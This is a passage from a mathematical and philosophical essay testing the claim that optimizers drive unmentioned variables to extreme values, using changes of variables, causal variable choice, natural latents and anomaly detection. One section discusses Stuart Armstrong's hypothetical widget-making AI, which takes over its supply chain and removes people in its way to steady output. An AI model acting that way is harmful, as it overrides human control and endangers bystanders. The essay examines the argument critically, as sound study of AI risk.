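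Neth's example without floors behaves the same way. As happiness x approaches its limit, beauty y falls toward minus infinity. If we substitute H = 2^x and B = 2^y, the feasible set becomes a triangle without the two edges where H or B would be 0, and B approaches 0. For example, y = −10 becomes B ≈ 0.001. In both descriptions, the better and better states approach no feasible state, and this remains true under every continuous invertible change of variables.

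Temperature looks similar but turns out differently. Consider a large number of atomic spins, each of which can be in a low-energy state or in an excited state with ε more energy. If p is the fraction of excited spins, the temperature T satisfies

1/T = (k/ε) · ln((1 − p)/p),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Choose units in which ε/k is 1. With a quarter of the spins excited, T is about 0.9. With 49 per cent excited it is about 25, and with 49.9 per cent about 250. As p approaches one half, the temperature passes every bound.

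Yet the state with exactly half the spins excited is possible. Its energy is halfway between the energies with no spins excited and with all of them excited, and its value of 1/T is 0. With more energy, T becomes negative, starting from huge negative values. In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound found evidence of such negative temperatures in the nuclear spins of a lithium fluoride crystal. These states are hotter than any with a positive temperature, in that heat flows out of them into ordinary matter. The quantity −1/T increases smoothly from the coldest state to the hottest.

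Half-excited is also where an optimizer maximizing disorder would stop, since that state has the most possible arrangements. A hundred spins can have fifty excited in about 10²⁹ ways, but none excited in only one. An observer recording the temperature T would report that the optimizer had driven it to infinity, while one recording energy would report that the optimizer had stopped halfway.

With the spins, the series of better and better states approaches a feasible state at which T has no value, so T fails as a variable there and the infinity is an artefact. With the standard deviation, whether the series approaches a feasible state depends on whether σ = 0 describes something that could happen. Anyone who claims that an optimizer sends some quantity to infinity should therefore also establish whether the series approaches a feasible state.

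The table lists what each kind of change preserves. The entries on runaway values concern single variables.

| Change of variables | Set of optimal states | End of range | Nearness to an end | Boundary point | Vertex | Runaway value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New unit and zero for each variable | Kept | Kept | Kept, as a share of the range | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Continuous increasing rescaling of each variable | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost | Kept, but a finite limit can become an infinite one |
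| Invertible linear mixing, such as u = x + y and v = x − y | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Any continuous invertible change with the same number of variables | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Adding a redundant variable, such as the unspent share | Kept | Kept for the old variables | Kept for the old variables | Lost, since every state becomes one | Kept | Kept for the old variables |
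| Many-to-one parameterization, such as x = z² | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

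## What counts as a variable, and as an unmentioned one

Premise 2 of the corner-solution argument is that only k of the n variables that describe the world appear in the objective. The example of the treasurer's books already casts some doubt on this premise, because both variables appear in its objective, (u + v)/2. A defender of Russell could reply that his claim does not apply to the books, since they leave no variable unmentioned. That reply does not work for a different pair of variables.

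Suppose a council can change its spending on roads by x million and on parks by y million, subject to |x| + |y| ≤ 1. It cares only about roads, so it raises roads spending by a million and leaves parks spending alone. One clerk describes the changes with x and y. Another uses x and w = x + y, the change in total spending. Both clerks write the objective as x, which leaves one variable unmentioned, and both describe the same optimum. At that optimum, the first clerk's unmentioned variable, y, is 0, the middle of its range, while the second clerk's, w, is 1, the largest value the constraint allows.

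The same method can put the unmentioned variable anywhere in its range. Let z = y + cx, where c is a fixed number between −1 and 1. On the diamond, z runs from −1 to 1 for any such c, and at the optimum it equals c. If c is 0.5, z is three quarters of the way up its range.

Even in the budget triangle, the example that fits Russell's claim best, the unmentioned variable need not be extreme. If we replace parks spending y with z = y + x/2, then z runs from 0 to 1 on the triangle and is 0.5, the middle of its range, at the optimum, where roads get everything. Parks still get nothing, and the objective is still x.

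A variable counts as mentioned in an objective if changing it, with the other listed variables held fixed, changes the objective. Suppose the objective is x, the money spent on roads, and y is the money spent on parks. If the list is x and y, raising y with x fixed leaves the objective unchanged, so y is unmentioned. If the list is instead y and the total budget w, the objective becomes w − y. Raising y with w fixed then lowers the objective, because the extra money for parks has to come from roads, so y is mentioned.

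### How many variables a goal mentions

The same freedom exists for almost any smooth objective f. At a state that is not a stationary point, f has a nonzero slope in at least one variable, say x₁. We can replace x₁ with f itself and keep the other variables. The *inverse function theorem* guarantees that this is a smooth, invertible change of variables near that state. In the new list, the objective is the first variable, and the other n − 1 variables are unmentioned.

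If we replace the first variable, f, with q = f − x₂ − … − xₙ, the goal becomes f = q + x₂ + … + xₙ, which includes all n variables. Subtracting only some of the other variables gives a formula with fewer than n. The k in Russell's sentence can therefore be anything from 1 to n without any change to the goal.

The result fails at a stationary point, where the objective f has a slope of zero in every variable of every smooth list. f cannot be one of the variables there, because it would have a slope of 1 in itself. The result is also local. Near the top of a round hill, the contour lines are closed loops, so no smooth list that covers the whole hilltop can include height as a variable. But Russell's worry is mainly about optima on the boundary, where the objective would keep rising if the limits allowed it, and the result holds at those states.

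Neth's example shows how this affects premise 2. If we describe states by beauty and the true value t, which is the sum of happiness and beauty, then the objective t leaves beauty unmentioned, although it captures everything that matters in the example.

So even a perfect goal has unmentioned variables under some description, and having them cannot be a defect in itself. The proxy x is flawed because some states have equal happiness even though people prefer one of them to the other. That is a relation between two functions on world states, and it holds whichever variables we list.

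### Some variable is always extreme

Without a fixed list of variables, premise 4, that the unmentioned variables take extreme values, has a worse problem, because *some* variable is always at an end of its range. For any feasible state, the negative of the distance from that state assigns a number to each world state, so it is a variable, and it has its largest value at the chosen state. This is true even of last year's budget, which no optimizer chose.

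If there are at least three feasible states, there is also always a variable that is not extreme at the chosen state. One such variable assigns 0 to that state, −1 and 1 to two others, and values in between to the rest, so the chosen state is in the middle of its range. Neither fact depends on optimization, so the claim that optimizers produce extreme values is informative only for a restricted list of variables.

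Restricting the list of variables helps, but the choice of starting variables still needs a justification. If only linear combinations of x and y count as variables, the distance argument fails because distance is not one of them, and no non-constant variable is at an end of its range at an interior state. But this list depends on starting from x and y, and someone who starts from the logarithms of spending gets a different one.

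Researchers trying to explain neural networks in causal terms have faced the same problem. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an online essay, cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues showing that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no restriction on how parts of the network are matched to steps of the algorithm. Researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matchings, but the essay argues that this restriction is itself a modelling choice, which only human judgement about the data can validate.

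### Green, grue and the weather

Philosophers know this problem from the study of induction. In a 1955 book, Nelson Goodman defined the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, then those that nobody examines before that date are blue.

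Someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" has to refer to a date to define "green", just as we have to refer to one to define "grue". Grue looks contrived to us because we start with "green". Similarly, the total w looks like the derived quantity to a clerk who starts with x and y, but y can equally be derived from the other two, since y = w − x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives a related example by David Miller about how close a false theory is to the truth. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy has one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still has three. The weather can also be described by whether it is hot, "minnesotan" (both hot and rainy, or neither) and "arizonan" (both hot and windy, or neither). Today is all three. The forecast of cold, rainy and windy becomes cold, not minnesotan and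 not arizonan, which is three mistakes. The forecast of cold, dry and still becomes cold, minnesotan and arizonan, which is one.

Logic gives no reason to prefer the first vocabulary, because a day is rainy exactly when it is both hot and minnesotan, or neither. Miller's variables are also a reason for caution about premise 4, because each has only two values and so is always at an end of its range, whatever the weather.

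The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies that philosophers still defend. One is that some properties are natural in an absolute sense, so that "hot" and "rainy" correspond to real divisions in the world and "minnesotan" does not. This would supply the list that premise 4 needs, but it is unclear how anyone would know what is on it. If the natural properties are those of a finished physics, nobody has the list yet, and parks spending is unlikely to be on it. The encyclopedia suggests that naturalness might have empirical signs, such as whether a property takes part in genuine causal relations.

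The other reply is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because a possibility is partly defined by which others are next to it, and the vocabularies put different ones next to it. This is hard to accept. It implies that classical mechanics based on mass and position is a different theory from classical mechanics based on mass and momentum, and that the two clerks are describing different budgets even though every payment in them is the same.

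### Choosing variables by their causes and effects

The suggestion about causal relations leads to a more practical literature, since researchers have to choose variables before they can find out what causes what. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven criteria that the philosopher James Woodward has proposed for this choice. They include preferring variables that people could in principle manipulate independently of one another, that have unambiguous effects when manipulated, and whose causal relations are stable, meaning they persist when background conditions change.

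Independent manipulability rules out listing roads spending, parks spending and total spending together, because any two of them determine the third. It also rules out a list of x, y and the distance from a chosen state, because x and y determine that distance. It does not rule out replacing x and y with the distance and direction from that state, since each can change without the other everywhere except at the state itself. It also does not decide between y and w, because the council can raise roads spending while keeping parks spending fixed, or while keeping the total fixed by taking the money from parks.

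The philosopher Peter Spirtes makes this point in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* with two particles on a line, at positions P₁ and P₂, that do not affect each other. An equivalent description uses C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so changing one variable in the original description changes both in the new one. Likewise, setting C to 4 and leaving D at 8 moves both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

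Spirtes allows that the positions might be the real variables for the particles, because the particles are in different places, but not that this reasoning settles the matter for most of the things that people study. Changing C without changing D requires someone to move both particles at the same moment by matching amounts, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to do this reliably. But predicting the effects of a manipulation does not require that anyone produced it reliably or on purpose, and people who pass a law or prescribe a drug often do not know which variable they are manipulating. Variables such as GDP and inflation also do not occupy separate places. A town budget seems closer to GDP than to the particles. If the council votes first on the total and then on roads, it directly controls w and x, and parks get whatever is left.

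Statistical patterns are a better guide to choosing variables, though a limited one. Suppose that across many such pairs of particles the two positions are independent, each with a variance of 1. Then C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and nothing causes both. This violates the *causal Markov condition*, another of Woodward's criteria, which implies that causally unconnected variables are statistically independent. By this criterion, the positions are better variables than C and D.

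The independence condition does not rule out every alternative to P₁ and P₂. If the positions have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, then P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂, which are the treasurer's sum and difference, are also independent of each other. Spirtes notes that linear Gaussian systems always have infinitely many lists that satisfy the condition.

A further possibility is to prefer *sparse* causal relations, in which few variables directly affect one another. In another of Spirtes's examples, the only causal relation is that A affects B. When the system is rewritten in terms of 2A + B and A + 2B, it settles into a state in which each variable depends on the other, so the single causal arrow becomes a loop. Systems with loops are harder to learn about from data, and Spirtes knew of no method proven reliable for the most general kind that a translation can produce.

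We can choose between y and w by sparseness, but the choice depends on what else is on the list. If the list includes the number of trees, which parks money pays for, the list with y is sparser, because the number of trees then depends on y alone rather than on both x and w. If the list includes the town's tax bill instead, the list with w is sparser, because the bill then depends on w alone rather than on both x and y.

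Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, a large family of models that social scientists use. In these models, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random disturbance. Eberhardt found that the difficulty of telling such descriptions apart is quite general, though Spirtes's example might look artificial. He also examined how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could help select one list.

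Rice objects instead that Woodward's criteria serve causal modelling, which is only one of scientists' many aims. Rice also argues that scientists' choices of variables depend heavily on which measurements, data and mathematical techniques are available, so a variable's success in a model is weak evidence that it is natural. Even with a well-chosen list of causal variables, then, premise 4 would need a further argument that these are the right variables for judging whether an outcome is extreme.

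### Total cholesterol

The causal criteria are most persuasive when a variable is clearly a bad one, and total cholesterol is the usual example. Doctors once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks, but the total turned out to combine LDL, which causes them, with HDL, which prevents them. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a hypothetical trial in which patients with a medium total are 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high one. We can't infer the effect of lowering the total from this result, because a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both kinds or of high LDL and low HDL, which carry different risks.

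*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso 2021) shows that such a variable can also lead algorithms that infer causes from data to wrong results. Suppose that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the levels of HDL and LDL are independent. The diseases are then independent too, but they become related among patients with the same total cholesterol, because those with more HDL have less LDL. A standard algorithm given data on total cholesterol and the two diseases therefore infers that the diseases cause the cholesterol level.

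A total can also hide extreme values. Suppose that a patient's LDL can be anywhere from 100 to 160 mg/dL and HDL anywhere from 30 to 90. If a treatment puts LDL at 160 and HDL at 30, the total is 190, the middle of its range from 130 to 250. A doctor who looks only at the total sees nothing unusual, although both components are at the dangerous ends of their ranges.

This looks like a good reason to list LDL and HDL and leave out total cholesterol, but only when heart disease is among the variables being considered. Casini and colleagues define a variable as "ill-defined" only relative to a set of variables, so total cholesterol is well-defined alongside dairy consumption but becomes ill-defined when heart disease is added to the set. Dong likewise holds that manipulating total cholesterol may be ambiguous with respect to heart disease but not other outcomes. He recommends asking whether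 to use a variable as a cause in a particular kind of study, rather than whether it is a cause.

Total cholesterol also differs from the council's w in that a doctor who records only the total cannot recover LDL and HDL from it, while the clerk who records x and w loses no information. The case against total cholesterol is therefore partly that it discards information, and that part does not apply to w.

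### Variables that different models must share

A more recent approach is to look for variables that different observers must have in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different *latent variables*, which are variables they infer rather than observe. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

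The agents must agree on how to divide the observations into parts, say X₁ and X₂. A latent variable *mediates* between the parts if the parts are independent given its value, and the theorem assumes that both agents' latents do this. A latent variable is *redundant* if each part on its own determines it. A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. You can work out the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in a distant one.

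Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent variable is natural. If it is redundant, both X₁ and X₂ contain the information in it. Bob's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so any information they share must pass through it, and it therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Alice's guarantee must hold even if Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Her latent variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, so it is redundant. They also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

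This gives a principled way to reject some contrived variables. One such variable is the negative of the distance between the arrangement of a gas's molecules at any given time and their exact present arrangement. It is at its maximum now, but no single chunk determines it, so it is not a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge two limits of the theorem. The agents need observations in common, and some sets of observations have no natural latent.

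A further difficulty for premise 4 is that the theorem does not select a single natural latent, although any two for the same observations determine each other. Suppose that two separate archives each record both x and y, and that the pair (x, y) is a natural latent for the archives. Then so is the pair (x, w), because anyone who knows one pair can work out the other. Alice may therefore find the unmentioned variable in the middle of its range and Bob may find it at its maximum, even though they can translate each other's findings perfectly, because the theorem does not determine which numbers they use to express the information they share. The problem is less serious when the natural latent is a single number that varies over an interval, as temperature does. If the translation between two such latents is continuous, it must be increasing or decreasing throughout, so a value at an end of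 one range corresponds to a value at an end of the other.

Statisticians have long dealt with this freedom in *factor analysis*, which explains many measurements, such as test scores, by a few hidden factors. Rotation, which mixes the factors in certain ways, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, argues that the hidden factors remain partly indefinite even after a researcher fixes their number and the rotation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into one another, and describes natural latents as a first answer.

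### The variables people care about

Russell's own restriction is simpler than any of these. He warns about unmentioned variables that people care about, so the list could contain only those. This requires no theory of natural properties or causes, and it fits the argument, since premise 5 is about such variables. It also gives sensible answers on the diamond. A resident who cares about parks has no complaint about the optimum, because it leaves park funding unchanged, while one who cares about the tax bill may well object, because total spending is as high as it can be. Both are right about the variable they care about, and they don't have to agree on a single list.

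However, people also care about variables whose extreme values are good. Suppose a family likes its living room at 21 degrees, and the heating can produce anything from 15 to 27. At 21 degrees, the temperature is in the middle of its range. The family also cares about its comfort, which is at its maximum at 21 degrees and falls as the temperature moves away in either direction. In Neth's example, people care about the true value, which is at the top of its range in the best state.

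So restricting the list to variables people care about gives premise 4 some content but makes premise 5 false for some of those variables. One could keep temperature and remove comfort, but that choice would need a justification. One could instead state which values of each variable are bad and how bad they are, but then the word "extreme" would hardly be needed, because one could ask directly how much people lose.

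### Variance as a late addition to the list

In an Alignment Forum post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong interprets "extreme" as "unusual" and tests how long a list of variables can grow. He considers an AI that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it has a reason to take over whatever it can use. If its goal is to make 15, Armstrong argues, it would still push the *variance* of its output, which measures how much the output fluctuates, to an unusual value, even though 15 is an ordinary number.

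Suppose the AI's reward is −(v − 15)², where v is its output. Random events affect production, so a policy leads to a range of possible outputs with some average m. The error v − 15 is the sum of v − m, the random part, and m − 15, the gap between the average and the target. Its square is

(v − 15)² = (v − m)² + 2(v − m)(m − 15) + (m − 15)².

Now take the average of each term. The average of (v − m)² is the variance of v. The middle term averages to zero, because v − m does. The last term is a constant. Therefore

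expected reward = −(variance of v) − (m − 15)².

The AI can make the last term zero by doing its job. To improve the reward further, it has to reduce the variance. Suppose an ordinary factory makes 13, 15 or 17 widgets a week with equal probability. Its average is 15 and its variance is about 2.67. With spare machines and a second supplier, it might make 15 widgets in 98 weeks out of 100, 14 in one week and 16 in another. The variance would then be 0.02, and the reward would rise from about −2.67 to −0.02. Armstrong suggests that a powerful AI would go further, taking control of its supply chain and removing people who might get in the way, so that it made exactly 15 every week.

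There are good reasons to add variance to the list. The distance trick finds an extreme variable for any state, but only after someone has picked the state. The variance follows algebraically from the objective before anyone knows what the AI will do, so the prediction that it will fall could be wrong. Variance also corresponds to something an engineer would measure.

But when output is described by its average and variance, the expected reward depends on both, so the variance is not an unmentioned variable. The variance seems unmentioned only when the list contains v and nothing else about output. Once the average is 15, the expected reward is exactly minus the variance, so the variance is as low as possible exactly when the expected reward is as high as possible. Armstrong's example is therefore a case of an optimizer bringing its own objective to an end of its range, which every successful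 optimizer does.

A variable assigns a number to a world state, but the variance belongs to the whole range of outcomes that a policy might produce, so it is also not a function of what happens in any one week. Taking a state to be a complete history fixes this. If the reward is the sum of −(v − 15)² over the weeks of a year, the same algebra applies to how much v fluctuates during that year, which is a function of what happened. This variable is still mentioned in the objective.

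The choice of variance also depends on the reward using squared error. If the reward is −|v − 15|, the AI reduces the average size of the error instead. If the reward is 1 for any output from 13 to 17 and 0 otherwise, the ordinary factory already earns the maximum every week, so steadier production would not increase the reward. An ordinary target therefore does not always lead to unusually low variance, but it does whenever the reward keeps rising as the errors shrink and the AI can shrink them.

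The harm in Armstrong's story comes from what the AI does to suppliers and bystanders, not from the steady supply of widgets itself. That harm depends on a further assumption that, past some point, the AI can steady its output only by controlling more of its surroundings. The assumption is plausible for a factory that depends on other people, but it is a claim about how the world works and doesn't follow from any choice of variables. Whether the resulting variance is "unusually" low is a separate question that depends on the setting, since a variance of 0.02 would be astonishingly low for a village pottery but high for an automated bottling line.

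## Extreme as unusual: rarity under a reference distribution

A variance of 0.02 would astonish a village potter because everyone knows roughly what potteries produce. A *reference distribution* makes this knowledge explicit as a probability distribution over world states, which serves as the standard for what is usual. A state counts as extreme if it belongs to an event that is very unlikely under that distribution. This definition doesn't depend on corners or ends of ranges, so it might avoid the problems that a change of variables causes for definitions that do.

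### Precise targets

In online discussions of AI risk, people have used this sense of "extreme" to argue for something close to Russell's conclusion. Human life depends on many conditions, such as oxygen in the air and sunlight at ground level, staying within narrow ranges. The argument is that optimizing hard for anything else pushes the world out of those ranges, even if the target is an unremarkable number. Holding the atmosphere's oxygen at exactly 21.456 per cent, for example, would require doing something very different from what happens naturally. The world could be arranged in so many ways that it would be an enormous coincidence if the best way to hit the target also looked normal. So if the world still looks normal, nobody has optimized very hard.

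This argument conflates two properties of a target: being small and being far from the current state. *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists them separately as reasons why optimization might take more effort. Suppose a room's temperature drifts between 20 and 22 degrees, with every value equally likely. The chance of finding it within 0.00001 degrees of 21 is one in 100,000, so the target is small, but 21 degrees is in the middle of the room's normal range. Any other temperature inside the range, specified just as precisely, would be equally unlikely. *Keeping* the room that close to 21 degrees for a year would be strange, but then the unusual quantity is the variance, as in Armstrong's widget example.

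A stronger version of the argument uses the goal to pick out the event. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes ranking all outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them. Let p be the probability that, without an optimizer, the outcome would rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The optimization power is then log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely without an optimizer, p is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits.

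On this measure, a powerful optimizer always brings about something that would rarely happen otherwise. This holds however the world is described, because the goal ranks world states and the probability belongs to a set of them. But it is nearly true by definition, and it concerns only the objective. Take the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, where the council cares about roads, x, and suppose that outcomes are uniformly distributed over the diamond without an optimizer. The event x ≥ 0.9 is a small triangle at the right-hand corner, with an area of 0.01 out of 2, so its probability is 0.005, or about 7.6 bits. Throughout that triangle, the change in parks spending, y, is between −0.1 and 0.1, its most likely values, so optimizing harder for roads makes the value of y more ordinary, even though the goal doesn't mention it.

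The measure also needs a distribution for the world without the optimizer. One commenter on the 2023 post objected that someone who fully understood an optimizer would find its results unsurprising, so the optimizer would seem to have no power. Another replied that the probability is conditional on there being no optimizer, so knowing more about the optimizer makes no difference. That seems right, but we still have to say what would have happened without the optimizer. A third commenter called this the entire problem, noting that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, but that it is not obvious how to derive the correct probabilities.

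### Uniform in which variable?

One shortcut is to treat all possible states as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides from 0 to 2 feet long. A cube with a side of 1 foot is in the middle of the range by length, but its volume of 1 cubic foot is only an eighth of the way up the range from 0 to 8 cubic feet.

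Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to 2 feet long. The probability that a cube's side is 1 foot or less is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas (0 to 4 square feet) are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes (0 to 8 cubic feet) are equally likely. Someone could choose any of these three distributions and claim to have assumed nothing about the factory.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied that problems in which we know the same things should get the same probabilities, so we should look for an assignment that does not change when we restate the problem in an equivalent form. Sometimes there is exactly one. If the sides run from half a foot to 2 feet, for instance, we can make all values of the *logarithm* of the side equally likely. The logarithm of the volume is three times that of the side, so the two assignments agree, and a 1-foot cube is in the middle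 of the logarithmic range by length, area and volume. This doesn't work for the original factory, whose cubes can be arbitrarily small, because the logarithm of the side then has no lower limit, and no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range.

Production records would settle the question better than any symmetry argument. If 40 per cent of the factory's cubes have sides below 1 foot, 40 per cent have volumes below 1 cubic foot, because they are the same cubes.

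### Probability and density

A continuous variable takes any exact value with probability zero, so statisticians work with its *density*, the probability per unit of the variable. It is easy to treat low density as another name for rarity, but only probability survives a change of variables. If f is a smooth invertible change from x to f(x), then

density at f(x) = (density at x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The determinant's size, |det J(x)|, is the factor by which f stretches small volumes near x. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more room, so the density falls.

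Suppose that all cube side lengths between 0 and 2 feet are equally common in the records. The density is then 1/2 per foot at every length L. Volume is L³, so the density by volume is 1/2 divided by the derivative, 3L². This gives 1/6 per cubic foot for a 1-foot cube and 1/24 for a 2-foot cube. Judged by density, the 2-foot cube is four times as unusual as the 1-foot cube by volume, but equally unusual by length. The probability that a cube has a side of at most 1 foot, and so a volume of at most 1 cubic foot, is 1/2 in both descriptions.

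This matters in practice because software for detecting fraud or failing machines often estimates the density of ordinary data and flags new cases where the density is low. The method has failed in surprising ways. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, did not flag pictures of house numbers as unusual. Some researchers blamed poor density estimates, and others blamed the peculiar geometry of data with many variables. But Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem.

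They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and computing capacity, a method should classify the same things as anomalous under every continuous invertible change of variables. The classification is supposed to be about the thing itself, and a photograph shows the same object whether it is stored as a bitmap or in another lossless format. Density-based methods violate this principle badly.

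A change of variables can remove all differences in density. With a single variable, it replaces each value with its percentile. With several, it replaces the first variable with its percentile, the second with its percentile among states that share the first variable's value, and so on. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, the new variables are uniform on a cube, so every point has density 1 and none is rarer than any other.

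Another construction can give the points almost any chosen densities. Suppose a river gauge runs from 0 to 1 metre. The water is in the lower half on nine days out of ten, and all levels within each half are equally likely. The density is 1.8 per metre in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half. If the gauge is repainted so that the lower half is nine times as long and the upper half is one-ninth as long, the densities swap. Levels in the upper half now have the higher density, even though the water is still there only one day in ten. Le Lan and Dinh generalize this by making the new density at each point equal any chosen continuous score s that stays above some positive number. They stretch only the last variable, by a factor of p/s at each point, where p is the old density. The new density is then p divided by p/s, which is s.

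Requiring the data to have a standard distribution in the new variables doesn't help either. With two or more variables, Le Lan and Dinh can exchange a typical point and an outlying one without changing the overall distribution. They first make the distribution uniform, then swap the two points by rotating a small region around them, with the rotation fading to nothing at the region's edge. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the original one. In a bell-shaped distribution, the point at the peak can trade places with one far out in the tail.

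Ordinary data can show the same problem without deliberate tampering. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels all have nearly the same colour, while the dark ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two groups have about the same density. A density test flags only a particular dark grey, although most people would call the white pixels the anomalies.

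### Choosing the event

None of these tricks changes the probability of a set of states, but someone still has to choose which set to call unusual. A *standard normal* variable follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There is a 5 per cent chance that its value is more than 1.96 from the average, a 5 per cent chance that it is above 1.645, and a 5 per cent chance that it is between −0.063 and 0.063. If the last range counts as unusual, the unusual values are the ones closest to the average. Le Lan and Dinh point out that there are infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into a usual 95 per cent and an unusual 5 per cent.

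Any state of a continuous world belongs to sets as improbable as we like, just as any state has some variable at an end of its range. So saying after the fact that an outcome belongs to a rare set is uninformative unless someone named the set beforehand or the set has some significance of its own, such as "the river floods the town".

Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing two distributions instead, one for ordinary cases and one for anomalies. The ratio of their densities at a point stays the same under every smooth invertible change of variables, because both densities are divided by the same stretching factor. This requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a similar point about detecting optimizers. A 10-bit outcome has only one chance in 1,024 of being matched or beaten without an optimizer. But if any optimizer in the area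 would have achieved at least 100 bits, the outcome is evidence that no optimizer is there.

The choice of event matters more when there are many variables. Suppose 100 independent variables each range from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Each variable has a 2 per cent chance of being within 0.01 of an end, so the chance that none of them is that close is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. There is therefore an 87 per cent chance that at least one variable is near an end, even though nobody has optimized anything. Anyone who searches a long description of the world for an extreme value should expect to find one. A better test would be to count how many variables are near an end. Ten or more would be surprising, since the probability of that is about one in 29,000.

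A world in which every variable is close to its average can be very unusual. If 100 independent variables are standard normal, their joint density is highest where all of them are at their average of 0. But the distance from that point, the square root of the sum of their squares, is nearly always close to √100 = 10, and the chance that it is below 5 is less than one in a trillion.

### Ordinary separately, strange together

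Suppose the lengths of people's left and right arms, measured in standard deviations from the average, are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. If someone's left arm is at 1 and their right arm is at −1, each arm is an ordinary length, since about a third of people are at least that far from the average. But the difference between the arms has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so its standard deviation is about 0.14. This person's difference of 2 is about 14 standard deviations from the average difference of 0.

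An observer who records the sum and the difference of the arm lengths, as the treasurer does with the budget, sees the oddity immediately. One who checks each arm separately never sees it. *Mahalanobis distance* gives both observers the same answer. For a point x, it is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the list of averages and Σ is the *covariance matrix*, which contains each variable's variance and a measure of how each pair varies together. For two standard normal variables a and b with correlation ρ, the expression under the root is (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²). At (1, −1) this is 3.98/0.0199 = 200, so the distance is about 14.1. At (1, 1) it is about 1. The probability of a pair at least as far out as (1, −1) is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

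Mozharovskyi and Valla (2022), in *Anomaly detection using data depth*, simulate a production line that takes two measurements of each item. They use 500 items as a reference and test eight new ones, four of them anomalous. Upper and lower limits on each measurement catch three of the anomalies but miss the fourth, whose measurements are each within the limits but unusual in combination. A limit on Mahalanobis distance catches all four.

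When Mozharovskyi and Valla repeat the exercise with a reference set of only 25 items that includes the anomalies, the same rule classifies all the anomalies as normal because they distort the estimated averages and covariances. A reference distribution estimated from a world that an optimizer has already reshaped could fail in the same way.

Mahalanobis distance is the basis of one kind of *statistical depth*, a family of measures of how central a point is. Mahalanobis depth is 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the distance, so it is 1 at the average and 1/201 at (1, −1). The *half-space depth* of a point in the plane is the smallest share of the data on either side of any straight line through the point, counting the line as part of both sides. It doesn't use averages or variances. If the distribution has a positive density throughout a bounded convex set, half-space depth is zero at the boundary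 of the set and positive inside. For example, the council's optimum is at a corner of the diamond, and a line through that corner can have the rest of the diamond on one side. The state as a whole therefore has zero depth, although parks spending is in the middle of its range.

The standard definition of depth requires *affine invariance*, meaning that depth does not change when we shift, rescale or linearly mix the variables. *Central subspace data depth* (2026) explains this as independence from the coordinate system and measurement scales. Some measures called depths do not meet this requirement. For example, *simplicial volume depth* averages the volumes of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, that have the point as one corner, so changing the units changes the result unless the user corrects for it.

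Even the measures that meet the requirement can give different results after a nonlinear change of variables. Suppose the logarithm of a town's annual flood damage is standard normal. A year at −3 on the logarithmic scale is 3 standard deviations below average. In money, the same year is only about 0.74 standard deviations below average, because a few disastrous years raise both the average and the standard deviation. The year is at about the 0.13th percentile on either scale.

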